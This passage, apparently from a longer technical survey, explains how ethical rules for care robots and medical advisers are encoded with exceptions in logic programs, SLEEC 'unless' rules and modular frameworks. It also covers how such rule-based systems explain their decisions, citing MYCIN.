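The two versions agree for every combination of facts, but the programmer has to rewrite the if-then condition at every step and work out where the brackets go. Mistakenly writing `if (due and not refuses) or lacks_capacity` would give the drug to every patient without capacity, whether or not a dose was due. Nested branches would make each edit smaller, because a new exception would replace one outcome with another test, but the programmer would still have to find and change the right branch.

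### Room for exceptions has to be there beforehand

The designer never had to edit an old line, but only because r1, r2 and r3 were each written with a named place for exceptions, before anyone knew what the exceptions would be. If r1 had been `give ← due`, no rule added later could have stopped the system from concluding `give` when a dose was due.

Rule r4 has no `not ab(r4)` condition, so the designer cannot add an exception to it by defining `ab(r4)`. To handle a patient who withdrew her advance refusal while she still had capacity, the designer would have to edit r4 or work around it with another rule for `ab(r2)` that repeats the condition about incapacity.

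In a house with several patients, the exception condition has to specify the patient, as in `give(P) ← due(P), not ab(r1, P)`. It also has to specify the rule, here `r1`, because otherwise a patient's refusal of a tablet would also suspend the robot's duty to report missed doses.

Even when the rules allow for exceptions, the designer has to decide which rule an exception belongs to. An allergy is an exception to r1. With the line `ab(r1) ← allergic`, the system withholds the drug, and the patient's incapacity does not cancel the exception.

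The advance refusal is less happily placed. Rule r4 only restores a refusal that the patient is making now. If she is unconscious, the knowledge base does not contain `refuses`, so the system cannot derive `ab(r1)` and the robot gives her the drug she refused in writing. People sign such documents for exactly this situation. One more line repairs the fault:

```
ab(r1) ← lacks_capacity, advance_refusal.
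```

Once the designer has added it, r4 makes no difference to whether the robot gives the drug.

An exception that is easy to add can still be hard to justify. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) study a care robot that must choose between respecting a patient's autonomy and preventing harm, partly based on how urgent the medicine is. A designer could add urgency to the four-line program with the line `ab(r2) ← critical`. The robot would then override any patient's refusal of a critical drug, even if the patient had full capacity. In Townsend and colleagues' view, human stakeholders have to make that choice, and the robot only executes the rules those stakeholders have written.

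### Exceptions that do not name the old rule

Anyone who adds an exception to r1 has to know that r1 exists and what it is called. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) removes that requirement for norms, which it treats as beliefs that an action is obligatory, optional or impermissible in some context. "Deontic" means concerned with obligation and permission, and a deontic rule is defeasible if further information can override it.

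They start from the default rules in Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, which have three parts:

```
prerequisite : justifications
─────────────────────────────
         consequent
```

The reasoner may add the consequent to its beliefs if the prerequisite holds and those beliefs contradict none of the justifications. A designer could use the justifications for particular exceptions, such as an allergy. Olson and colleagues use them to check whether the speaker has since made a contrary statement about a related action.

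In their example, a sister says "Do not help me cook". A prohibition also covers more specific actions, so one should not help her cook vegetables. Weeks later she says "Help me cook these vegetables". Her request blocks the inference about vegetables without anyone editing or mentioning the old prohibition. Under the same rule, the prohibition still applies to helping her with the meat. Four general rules of inference allow for exceptions to all the norms, so the designer has to provide for exceptions only once.

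In exchange, order matters because each statement here has a time, whereas a line in an answer set program has the same effect wherever it appears. If the sister first asks for help with the vegetables and then forbids any help with cooking, the general ban overrides the earlier request. Someone must also tell the system that helping to cook vegetables is a way of helping to cook.

Some statements look like exceptions to a rule but are compatible with it. Olson and colleagues give the example of "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional". An obligation to cook does not require any particular way of cooking, so the designer does not need to repair anything.

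### Tables, features and permissions

A stakeholder who cannot write logic may prefer to fill in a table. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a component that advises a machine on behalf of several parties, such as its manufacturer, its users and the law. In one example, a smart house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and can alert the authorities, the household or nobody. The paper compares three ways to record what each party wants.

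The simplest knowledge base is a single table that lists situations and the recommended decision for each. It is easy to understand, but its author has to choose the situations in advance and keep their number small. The four facts about the medication patient, each true or false, already produce sixteen situations, and recording whether she has an allergy doubles that to thirty-two.

In a pair of linked tables, one assigns features to situations and the other assigns decisions to combinations of features. Entries in the feature table are constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. In another example from Liao and colleagues, being a registered company in Norway counts as legally doing business there. Entries in the decision table are regulative norms, which specify what to do, for instance that anyone legally doing business in Norway must comply with European data protection law.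 For the care robot, clamping one's mouth shut might count as refusing, and the designer can add that to the feature table without changing the decision table.

One logical formula can cover many rows, and Liao and colleagues use permissive norms to add exceptions. For example, a general norm requires client confidentiality, but a permission lets the person bound by it break confidentiality when clients threaten themselves or others. Adding that permission does not change the general norm. A permission can also resolve an apparent dilemma. If one norm requires the house to alert the police and another forbids it, a permission may create an exception to one of them. They also cite the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin's argument that when a higher authority permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it, which makes a permission more than the absence of a ban.

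The three forms cope with different changes:

| Change | One table | Two linked tables | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different decision in one listed situation | change one cell | change a decision, which may affect other situations with the same features | add an exception that describes the situation |
| A new sign that a patient refuses | find and revise the rows where the sign matters | add an entry to the table of features | add one constitutive norm |
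| An exception that depends on a new fact | split the existing situations | add a feature and revise the decisions that depend on it | add one permissive norm |

The single table handles the first of these changes best, since someone can alter one cell and be certain that no other situation is affected. With a large set of rules, they can't be certain of this. But the table becomes unmanageable as soon as a new fact matters, and new facts are what a care robot is most likely to encounter.

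### From a principle to an "unless" rule

All these methods assume that someone has already turned principles such as autonomy and privacy into norms about particular actions. Since 2022, a group of philosophers, lawyers and engineers has developed a procedure for doing this, which produces SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Stakeholders list the relevant principles and what the robot can perceive and do. For each principle they choose a more concrete proxy. A proxy for autonomy, for example, can be obtaining a person's assent, which a robot that recognises speech can check for. The stakeholders then write basic rules, look for cases in which a rule would violate some other principle, and add exceptions for those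 cases.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, work through a rule for a nursing home. It starts from autonomy: when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them. That would expose a user who is undressed, so the stakeholders add an exception for privacy. But a user whose request is refused may become highly distressed, so they add another. In outline, the result is:

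```
IF the user asks for the curtains to be opened    THEN open them
UNLESS the user is undressed                      IN WHICH CASE keep them closed and explain why
UNLESS the user is highly distressed              IN WHICH CASE open them
```

Before a computer can use the rule, someone has to decide what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not also mean that the robot keeps them closed if she is undressed. They give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A speaker can add without contradiction that Ana may attend remotely if she is in Rome, so the original sentence suggests that she would be absent but does not state it.

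They therefore follow the logician W. V. O. Quine and translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". The phrase "in which case C" adds "if B, then C". This weaker reading allows exceptions to exceptions because it leaves open what happens to undressed users, so a later clause can specify it. On the stronger reading, the sentence about undressed users would already determine what happens to all of them, and the clause about distress would contradict it.

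Write C₀ for the condition that triggers the rule, C₁ and C₂ for the conditions of the two exceptions, and O₀, O₁ and O₂ for the corresponding obligations. The rule then becomes three ordinary implications:

```
C₀ and not C₁            → O₀
C₀ and C₁ and not C₂     → O₁
C₀ and C₁ and C₂         → O₂
```

For the curtains, they read:

```
asks and dressed                           → open
asks and not dressed and not distressed    → keep_closed and explain
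asks and not dressed and distressed        → open
```

If the user asks the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed and calm, only the middle implication applies, and the robot must keep them closed and explain why. If she is undressed and highly distressed, it must open them. Troquard and colleagues ran the rule in Prolog and in the answer set solver clingo. Their programs treat a user as undressed when they cannot derive that she is dressed, so if a camera fails to detect her clothes, the robot defaults to protecting her privacy. If they had made `undressed` the fact to be detected, the same failure would have led the robot to open the curtains.

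### Where the edit went

The English rule is elaboration tolerant because each new exception can be added at the end. The compiled version isn't, because a new exception also changes an existing implication. Suppose the stakeholders decide that even a distressed user should have the curtains kept closed while people are standing outside. The last implication now needs the extra condition `and not people_outside`, and a new implication has to follow it. This edit is unavoidable in classical logic, where adding an implication never withdraws a conclusion. A program can do the rewriting, though, so the stakeholders only need to look at the English version.

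Translating the curtain rule into abnormality predicates removes the edit altogether, provided that its last line also has a place for exceptions:

```
c1:   open ← asks, not ab(c1).
c2:   ab(c1) ← undressed, not ab(c2).
c3:   ab(c2) ← distressed, not ab(c3).
```

The clause about people outside then becomes one more line, `ab(c3) ← people_outside`. Abnormality predicates also make long rules shorter, because each exception adds one line of fixed length. In the compiled implications, each line repeats the conditions of the lines before it, so their total length can grow with the square of the length of the rule. A rule with ten exceptions has eleven conditions in English and seventy-six when compiled.

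Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of these rules is coNP-complete, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as checking that a propositional formula is always true. This has not been a practical obstacle for the small rule sets written so far. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes through exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. Evaluating the rules took under two milliseconds on average, and the whole cycle from a change in conditions to the robot's new instruction took 76 milliseconds. In artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

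In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) drop "unless" because they think it makes logical mistakes more likely. They rewrite the curtain rule as a chain: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, keep them closed; else open them. The chain is easy to follow, but adding a new exception for distressed users requires replacing the final "else".

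They also point out that a word like "dressed" has degrees. In one of their examples, a sock scores 0.12, a hat 0.11, and a user counts as dressed at 0.8, so someone wearing only a sock and a hat is undressed. A user with different standards can change the scores or the threshold without editing the rule about curtains. Like the table of features, this separates what counts as dressed from what to do about it.

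### Which "unless" wins

An exception added to the end of a rule can either qualify only the exception before it or override everything before it whenever its condition holds. Troquard and colleagues adopt the first reading and mention the second in a footnote. Their example does not distinguish the two, because the robot opens the curtains under both readings if a user is dressed and highly distressed.

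An exercise rule from De Sanctis and colleagues does tell them apart. When a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions in this order:

- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

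The robot follows the reading on which each exception qualifies the one before. Here is what that means for patients with physical problems, compared with the reading on which the last true condition wins:

| Patient with physical problems from the exercises | Each exception qualifies the one before | Last true condition wins |
|---|---|---|
| completed the repetitions | shows the next exercise | alerts a nurse |
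| stopped early, not yet encouraged | encourages the patient | alerts a nurse |
| stopped early, already encouraged | alerts a nurse | alerts a nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem before interrupting a session, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control program. Still, a nurse who read the rule in English could easily expect it to protect all three patients. Someone who adds a safety exception at the end of such a rule needs to know which interpretation the system uses, because under the one used here the exception may never take effect.

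Calinescu and colleagues use a language in which the last true condition takes precedence. One of their rules requires a home-care robot to call the emergency services within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would leave that person without help. The robot treats silence as a lack of assent, which is the reverse of the error in the four-line program, where the system treated a patient's silence as a lack of refusal.

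They repair the rule by editing the exception so that it applies only if the person does not assent and is responsive. They could also have added a further clause in their language, "unless the person is unresponsive, then call", which would have taken precedence whenever its condition held. Either way, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response, and no notation reduces that work.

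### Finding the missing exceptions

A computer can find faults like the one in the emergency rule. Calinescu and colleagues describe a method that takes the rules and a list of things that must remain possible, such as calling for help when someone lies unresponsive. It searches for a sequence of events in which the robot obeys the rules and the required thing happens. If there is none, the rules are too restrictive. The method can also search for sequences in which the robot obeys every rule and still does something on a list of harms. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for this kind of analysis and reports a trial on four case studies with four stakeholders. The tool helped them understand and resolve problems in their rules, but it does not yet suggest repairs.

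People also find missing exceptions. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, one at a time, and arrived at the nine rules by revising their draft throughout the interviews. One comment led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. Another revision replaced the last exception in the rule for starting a training session. The old exception concerned physical discomfort, and the new one covers a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot now asks whether it may keep the door open, and two further rules cover the patient's answer.

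Their system makes either kind of change easy to install because it keeps the rules in a separate model that engineers can replace while the robot is running. In all 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, it produced the obligation that the rules required. The tests compared the system's output with its own rules, so they could not reveal a missing exception.

### Acting before the list is complete

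One objection to this approach is that nobody can list every exception. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances. They say that deciding when a set of exceptions is sufficient is still an open problem. If moral rules have unlimited exceptions, a rule with three "unless" clauses is wrong about an unlimited number of cases, and it still is after a fourth clause is added.

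The usual reply is that a default rule does not need a complete list of exceptions. The condition `not ab(r1)` holds as long as the system cannot derive an exception, so the robot can give medicine from its first day, and the designer can add exceptions as people discover them. A rule in classical logic would have to name every possible exception, and the robot could not act until it had established that none of them applied. Liao and colleagues concede that stakeholders must predict the sensitive situations in advance, but they compare their system with the law, which legislators amend when a new threat appears.

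This reply explains how a robot can act on an incomplete list, but it does not make the action safe. In a case that nobody foresaw, the robot behaves as it would if nothing were wrong. De Sanctis and colleagues define the ethically acceptable states of their system as those that trigger none of its rules, and they assume that the rules are complete. If a rule is missing, the system also treats the states that rule should have covered as acceptable. Amending the rules afterwards works well when the mistake is minor, such as bringing a cup of tea at the wrong time, but not when the robot has given a fatal dose.

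A designer can limit the damage by making ignorance itself an exception:

```
ab(r1) ← not asked_today.
```

With this line, the robot gives no medicine to a patient nobody has asked that day, whatever else the knowledge base contains or omits. The line covers only one kind of ignorance, and each such line makes the robot less useful, so such lines make most sense for actions that cannot be undone. Calinescu and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should not build the robot if the stakeholders cannot settle on a stable combination of rules and abilities.

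## Separating facts, causes, values and principles

A rule such as `ab(r1) ← allergic` combines a fact about what the drug does to an allergic patient, a view that this is bad for her, and a principle about when a bad effect rules out an action. If one of these changes, the designer has to work out which rules depended on it. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) puts facts, causes, values and principles into separate parts of an answer set program, so that a designer can replace one part without changing the others.

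### Stating a verdict and deriving it

They were reacting against earlier programs in which, they argue, the programmer had already made the moral judgement. Their main example is the trolley problem, in which a train is about to kill five workers. In one version, the agent can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the agent can stop the train by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill the onlooker. Most people accept the first action and reject the second. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by forbidding the use of a bad effect to achieve a good one.

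Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya wrote both versions as logic programs in 2007. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, quote the lines that tell them apart:

```
end(saveMen, niKill(N)) ← turnSide, kill(N).
end(saveMen, iKill(N))  ← human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N).
intentionalKilling      ← end(saveMen, iKill(Y)).
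falsum                  ← intentionalKilling.
```

The label `iKill` stands for intentional killing and `niKill` for unintentional killing. The last line rules out any action that leads to `intentionalKilling`. The programmer decided which killing was intentional when writing the first two lines, and the program only passes that decision on. Berreby and colleagues replace the labels with general rules, one of which reads, slightly shortened:

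```
impermissible(A) ← consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
                   undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
```

Under one rule, an action is impermissible if one of its bad consequences prevents another bad event. The rule contains nothing about trains. The program uses a separate description of the tracks to derive that pushing the onlooker causes a fatal crash, and that this crash prevents the one that would have killed the five workers, so it rejects the push. Diverting the train also kills someone, but the rule does not forbid it, because the train has already left the workers' track and the death prevents nothing.

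The complaint is slightly unfair to the earlier program, whose condition `stopTrain(X)` does record the morally important feature of the case, that a person's body stopped the train. But the line applies only to trains. To cover a surgeon who kills one patient to obtain organs for others, the programmer would have to write another line and choose another label.

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes two other shortcuts. Some programs make the death a direct effect of pulling the lever. They therefore treat pulling the lever much like shooting someone, which the doctrine of double effect forbids as bad in itself. Other programs compare the world before and after the action and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the train turns, these programs attribute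 that death to the agent at the lever.

### Four models and what passes between them

The 2017 framework has four parts, which its designers call models:

| Model | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | the actions to be tested, the initial situation, and the preconditions and effects of events | a trace of which events occur and which facts hold at each moment |
| Causal model | that trace and the same descriptions of events | a trace of which events are consequences of which |
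| Model of the Good | values or rights, their weights, and how events bear on them | a judgement of which events are good or bad, and how much |
| Model of the Right | the causal trace, the judgements of good and bad where a principle needs them, and any aims or prohibitions | a verdict on each action under each principle |

The action model uses the event calculus, a formalism that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Events in this formalism start and end fluents, which are facts that can change over time. Berreby and colleagues distinguish actions, which happen only if an agent performs them, from automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold. The causal model links an event to the fluents it brings about, and a fluent to the events for which it is a precondition. The model follows these links to find indirect consequences.

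The first two models contain no ethics. The model of the Good can judge events by values or by rights. When it uses values, an event is good if it displays a value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. When it uses rights, there is no neutral category, and an event that affects people is bad if it violates the right and good if it does not. To weigh an event, the model multiplies the number of people affected by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right. Some principles in the model of the Right, such as a ban on killing, ignore these weights.

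Running the models one after another also saves time. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version published by the same three researchers in 2018, reports that the separate runs took 1.8 seconds on a medical example, compared with 14 seconds for a single combined program.

### Three treatments, eight principles

In the 2017 version of that example, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every 100 patients, the results are:

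| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Of the 50 patients cured under Gamma, the drug itself cures only 20. The other 30 recover because each receives an organ from one of the 30 patients whom Gamma kills. The causal model therefore finds a chain that Alpha and Beta lack:

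```
give(gamma) → kill(30) → cure(30)
```

Berreby and colleagues simulate each treatment and judge it by eight principles, first with helpfulness as the only value and then with the right to life in its place. Curing a patient counts as helpful, killing one as the opposite, and leaving one unchanged as neither.

| Principle | Forbids an action if | Permits under helpfulness | Permits under the right to life |
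|---|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | it has bad consequences and no good ones | Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs | its total weight is negative | Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Act utilitarianism | another action has a higher total | Gamma | Alpha |
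| Rule utilitarianism | all the actions under the same rule have a negative total between them | Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Alpha, Beta, Gamma |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it has an effect on people that is not its aim | none | none |
| Doctrine of double effect | it is bad in itself, a bad effect leads to a good one, or its total is negative | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

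The whole change from helpfulness to the right to life consists of deleting four lines and adding three, shown here in shorter notation:

```
delete:  standard(V) ← value(V).
         value(helpfulness).
         displays(cure, helpfulness).
         displays(kill, neg(helpfulness)).

add:     standard(R) ← right(R).
         right(life).
         violates(kill, life).
```

The first line of each group makes values, or rights, the standard for judging events.

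Four of the 24 verdicts flip. The cause lies in how the framework defines rights. Leaving a patient unchanged does not violate the right to life, so it counts as good, exactly as much as a cure does:

| Treatment | Total under helpfulness | Total under the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

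Alpha's total rises from −5 to 60, so benefits versus costs now permits it. The doctrine of double effect now permits it too, because the negative total was the only reason Alpha was forbidden under it. The other two changes are under act utilitarianism, which permits only the treatment with the highest total. That treatment was Gamma and is now Alpha, so Alpha becomes permitted and Gamma forbidden.

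Because every patient who survives counts the same, the total under the right to life is always 100 minus twice the number killed, regardless of how many are cured. A pill that did nothing would score 100 and beat a drug that cured 99 patients and killed one. The flips therefore come more from this way of defining a right than from any deep disagreement between valuing help and valuing life.

In the journal version, Berreby and colleagues drop the definition and count an event as good only if it restores what the right protects. Under the new definition, the three treatments total −20, −25 and −30, because curing a living patient does not restore her life. The benefits-versus-costs principle would then forbid all three, as would the principle against purely detrimental actions.

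The designer could also keep helpfulness and add the right to life, which would be an additive elaboration in McCarthy's sense. With equal weights, the totals become 55 for Alpha, 55 for Beta and 60 for Gamma. Alpha then satisfies the benefits-versus-costs and double-effect principles, but Gamma remains the best option under act utilitarianism. Adding the right and substituting it for helpfulness are both easy edits to the same module, but they lead a utilitarian doctor to different treatments.

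### The Kantian rule

The framework makes principles easy to install, but a designer still has to check that each rule expresses the principle it is named after. Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as means. Slightly shortened, its encoding is:

```
imp(kant, A) ← cons(A, E), involves_people(E), not aim(A, E).
```

Here `imp` means impermissible, and `cons(A, E)` means that event E is a consequence of action A. The rule forbids an action that causes any event that involves people and is not the action's aim. The doctor aims to cure, but all three treatments also kill, so the rule forbids all three.

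But an unintended effect on someone is different from using that person as a means. The patients who die from Alpha and Beta contribute nothing to anyone's cure. The rule would even forbid a drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, because that outcome involves her and is not the aim. It also wrongly permits a murder if the victim's death is the aim and nobody else is affected.

In the journal version, Berreby and colleagues narrow the rule to bad effects, as a first approximation. This clears the drug that leaves one patient unchanged, but the rule still forbids Alpha, Beta and Gamma, and still permits the murder. A rule closer to Kant's wording would require the effect on a person to lead to the aim:

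```
imp(means, A) ← cons(A, E1), cons(E1, E2), involves_people(E1),
                not aim(A, E1), aim(A, E2).
```

This rule forbids only Gamma, where the deaths supply the organs for 30 of the cures. It still misses the murder and ignores whether the donors agreed. In the framework's favour, the designer can write the rule without changing the other three models, because the causal trace already contains the link from deaths to cures.

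Rule utilitarianism's verdicts depend on a different choice, namely which rule each action falls under. In the 2017 example, all three treatments are instances of giving uncertain cures, and their combined total is 20, so the principle permits them all. The journal version puts Alpha under its own rule, where its −5 counts alone, so the principle forbids it. The programmer supplies both groupings as facts.

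### A misnamed principle

The printed rules for the doctrine of double effect contain a plainer fault. Shortened in the same way, the three that forbid actions are:

```
imp(dde1, A) ← bad(A).
imp(dde2, A) ← cons(A, E1), cons(E1, E2), bad(E1), good(E2).
imp(dde3, A) ← imp(benefitsCosts, A).
```

The first rule forbids actions that are bad in themselves. It excludes none of the treatments, since giving a drug harms people only through later events. The second rule forbids an action if one of its bad effects leads to a good one, which excludes Gamma. The third rule is supposed to forbid any action that fails the benefits versus costs principle, but it uses the name `benefitsCosts`, while the rule that defines the principle uses `benCosts`. No rule can derive `imp(benefitsCosts, A)`, so the third rule never applies.

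The program as printed permits Alpha under helpfulness, even though Alpha's total is −5 and the results table lists it as forbidden. Double effect would therefore permit Alpha both before and after the change of values, so the change would flip three verdicts instead of four.

The results match what the program would produce if the two names agreed, so the mistake is probably in the printed listing and not in the code that produced the table. The same mismatch appears in a French conference version, *Cadre Déclaratif Modulaire pour Représenter et Appliquer des Principes Éthiques* (2017), and in the journal version, where the principle has the shorter name `benC`. Berreby and colleagues also state in the journal version that double effect is at least as strict as benefits versus costs in every case. If they had run the printed rule, Alpha would be a counterexample. The journal version also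 has a second slip, declaring a value as `respectTDead` and then using it as `respectDead`, which would leave the value without effect.

Such slips are easy to miss because the program remains valid. A fourth rule, `per(dde, A)`, permits any action that the program cannot prove is forbidden by the other three. Under negation as failure, the program treats a misspelt prohibition like one that does not apply, so the error makes the system more permissive. A designer can catch it with a test case like Alpha, which only the third condition excludes.

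### Changes that cross the boundaries

The separation works best when a new module produces the same kind of output as the old one. Causation is a good example. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a village whose water plant can cope only with pollution below a certain threshold. Two factories upstream each discharge enough waste to reach it. If both discharge at once, a test that counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it identifies neither factory, because the waste from either one would have been enough to cut off the water. Sarmiento and colleagues use a definition based on the work of the legal theorist Richard Wright, which identifies both factories as causes. If one discharges hours before the other, the definition identifies only the earlier one. A designer could replace the old causal model with such a definition without revising principles that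 depend only on what an action caused.

Saving someone is harder to represent, because it consists of an event not happening and the basic causal model records only events that occur. To handle the trolley problem, the journal version adds a second relation, `prevents`, to the causal trace. The principles then need new rules to use it. For example, preventing harm has to count towards an action's total, and double effect has to forbid preventing one harm by means of another. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that when a trace becomes more expressive, the other models have to adapt.

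In 2017, Berreby and colleagues proposed the engine that drives the action model as "unique and unvarying", while allowing the other parts to change. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) had to change the engine to represent omissions, such as leaving a child to drown. An agent who has just omitted an action should not count as omitting it again at the next moment, but the engine's rule for when an event is ready to occur did not allow for that exception. The paper replaced the rule with separate ones for automatic events, actions and omissions.

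Even a purely factual choice can change which actions a principle permits. In the 2017 program, Alpha kills 20 people in one event, which is less bad than the single event in which Beta kills 25. The journal version divides the patients into groups of five, so each death event consists of five deaths whichever treatment the doctor gives. The worst consequence is then the same for all three treatments, so the principle of the least bad consequence, which had permitted only Alpha, permits them all. Berreby and colleagues noticed this and added a version of the principle that totals the harm, which again permits only Alpha.

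A change to one module can also affect more than one action. The journal version adds a second value, respect for the dead, which the transplants violate. This lowers Gamma's total from 20 to −10 and leaves Beta's at 5. Act utilitarianism now recommends Beta instead of forbidding it. Rule utilitarianism, which had permitted Beta, now forbids it because Beta shares a rule with Gamma and their combined total has become negative.

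Intentions are the most serious difficulty. Suppose two doctors give Beta, one to cure patients and the other to get rid of some of them. The same events occur with the same causes and values, so the double-effect rules permit both. The traditional doctrine would condemn the second doctor, since it also requires that the agent not intend the bad effect. In 2015, Berreby and colleagues merged this condition with the one about means, assuming that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. They noted that the two conditions differ once a program represents intentions explicitly. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose doctrine of triple effect they hoped to model later, argues that a rational agent need not intend the means to an end.

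The framework does have a predicate for aims, which only the Kantian rule uses. A designer could try to give double effect its missing condition with one more line:

```
imp(dde4, A) ← aim(A, E), bad(E).
```

In the 2017 program, this line has no effect on the doctrine's verdicts until someone also edits `per(dde, A)`, which lists the conditions by name. The journal version avoids that edit because every condition has the head `imp(dde, A)` and one general rule permits whatever no condition forbids. A designer can therefore add a fourth condition without changing the others.

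That still does not distinguish the two doctors. The predicate `aim(A, E)` links an aim to an action but not to the person who performs it, so a program given the second doctor's aim would condemn the first doctor as well. The designer would have to add the agent to the predicate and revise every rule that uses it. The programmer would still have to state the aims as facts, much as Pereira and Saptawijaya stated which killings were intentional. To derive the aims, the program would need a model of what each doctor wants and believes, which none of the four models provides.

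## What transparency means, and how a rule-based system explains a decision

If a program condemns a doctor for her aim, she can look up the fact that condemned her, but she won't find out why the programmer believed it. Whether such a program is transparent depends on what one expects to see. People use the word for at least four things:

| What people can see | A question it answers about the care robot |
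|---|---|
| the rules | What would the robot do if a patient refused? |
| a trace of one decision | Which rules and facts led it to withhold this dose? |
| a justification | Why should a patient's refusal count? |
| the strategy | Why does it warn a patient before it notifies the overseer? |

Liao and colleagues list trace, justification and strategy as types of explanation in their paper on the eldercare robot. A trace records the rules and facts a system used to reach a conclusion. A justification is an account of why the conclusion is warranted, including the grounds for the rules. A strategy is the system's plan for deciding what to find out or do first.

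A manufacturer can provide any of these without the others. If it published every rule but kept no log, nobody could find out which rules applied at eight o'clock on Tuesday. A patient who received a trace of her own case, but was not shown the rules, could not check how the robot treats anyone else.

Designers and patients also need different things from an explanation. A designer wants to find and repair faults. To catch the misspelt prohibition in the double-effect program, she needs the exact names of the rules and some sign that one of them never applied. A patient wants to understand the decision and perhaps contest it. She needs to know, in ordinary words, what the robot took to be true of her, which of those facts determined the decision, and what justifies the rule. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, link this need to the European Union's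 data protection regulation, which calls for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

### A complete trace that leaves out the reason

Stanford researchers developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, argue that both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to get an explanation.

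In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection). The physician typed WHY three times. MYCIN first replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, then that immunosuppression would help determine whether he had received corticosteroids, and finally that steroids were evidence about which bacteria were causing his meningitis. Each reply included the rule that connected the two steps.

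William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, tried to use the same rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he reports how little the explanations could do for a student. His main example is a rule not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The reasoning behind it runs:

```
tetracycline in a young child
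→ the drug settles in growing bones
→ the teeth discolour
→ an undesirable change to the body
→ do not give tetracycline
```

MYCIN's rule links the first line directly to the last. A trace containing the child's age, the rule and the conclusion would be complete, because MYCIN used nothing else. But a physician could not tell from it whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or stop her heart. As Clancey points out, tetracycline won't kill her but a dangerous infection might, so a physician who knows the reason for the rule may decide to break it.

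The missing lines include facts about causes and a judgement of value, which the modular framework of Berreby and colleagues would store separately. MYCIN's numbers also combined the two. One rule gave a weight of 0.4 to the bacterium *E. coli* as the cause of meningitis in a patient on steroids. Clancey explains that such weights generally reflected costs and benefits as well as likelihood, such as how important it was to consider a given cause when choosing a treatment.

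The physicians who supplied the rules could leave out the steps between tetracycline and stained teeth because those steps are the same for every child, so a program can reach the right answer without testing them. Many physicians also could not readily explain rules that they believed and followed. Even deciding where an explanation should stop is difficult, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the chemistry of how the drug binds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a pattern they already know, such as that doctors avoid drugs with undesirable effects on the body.

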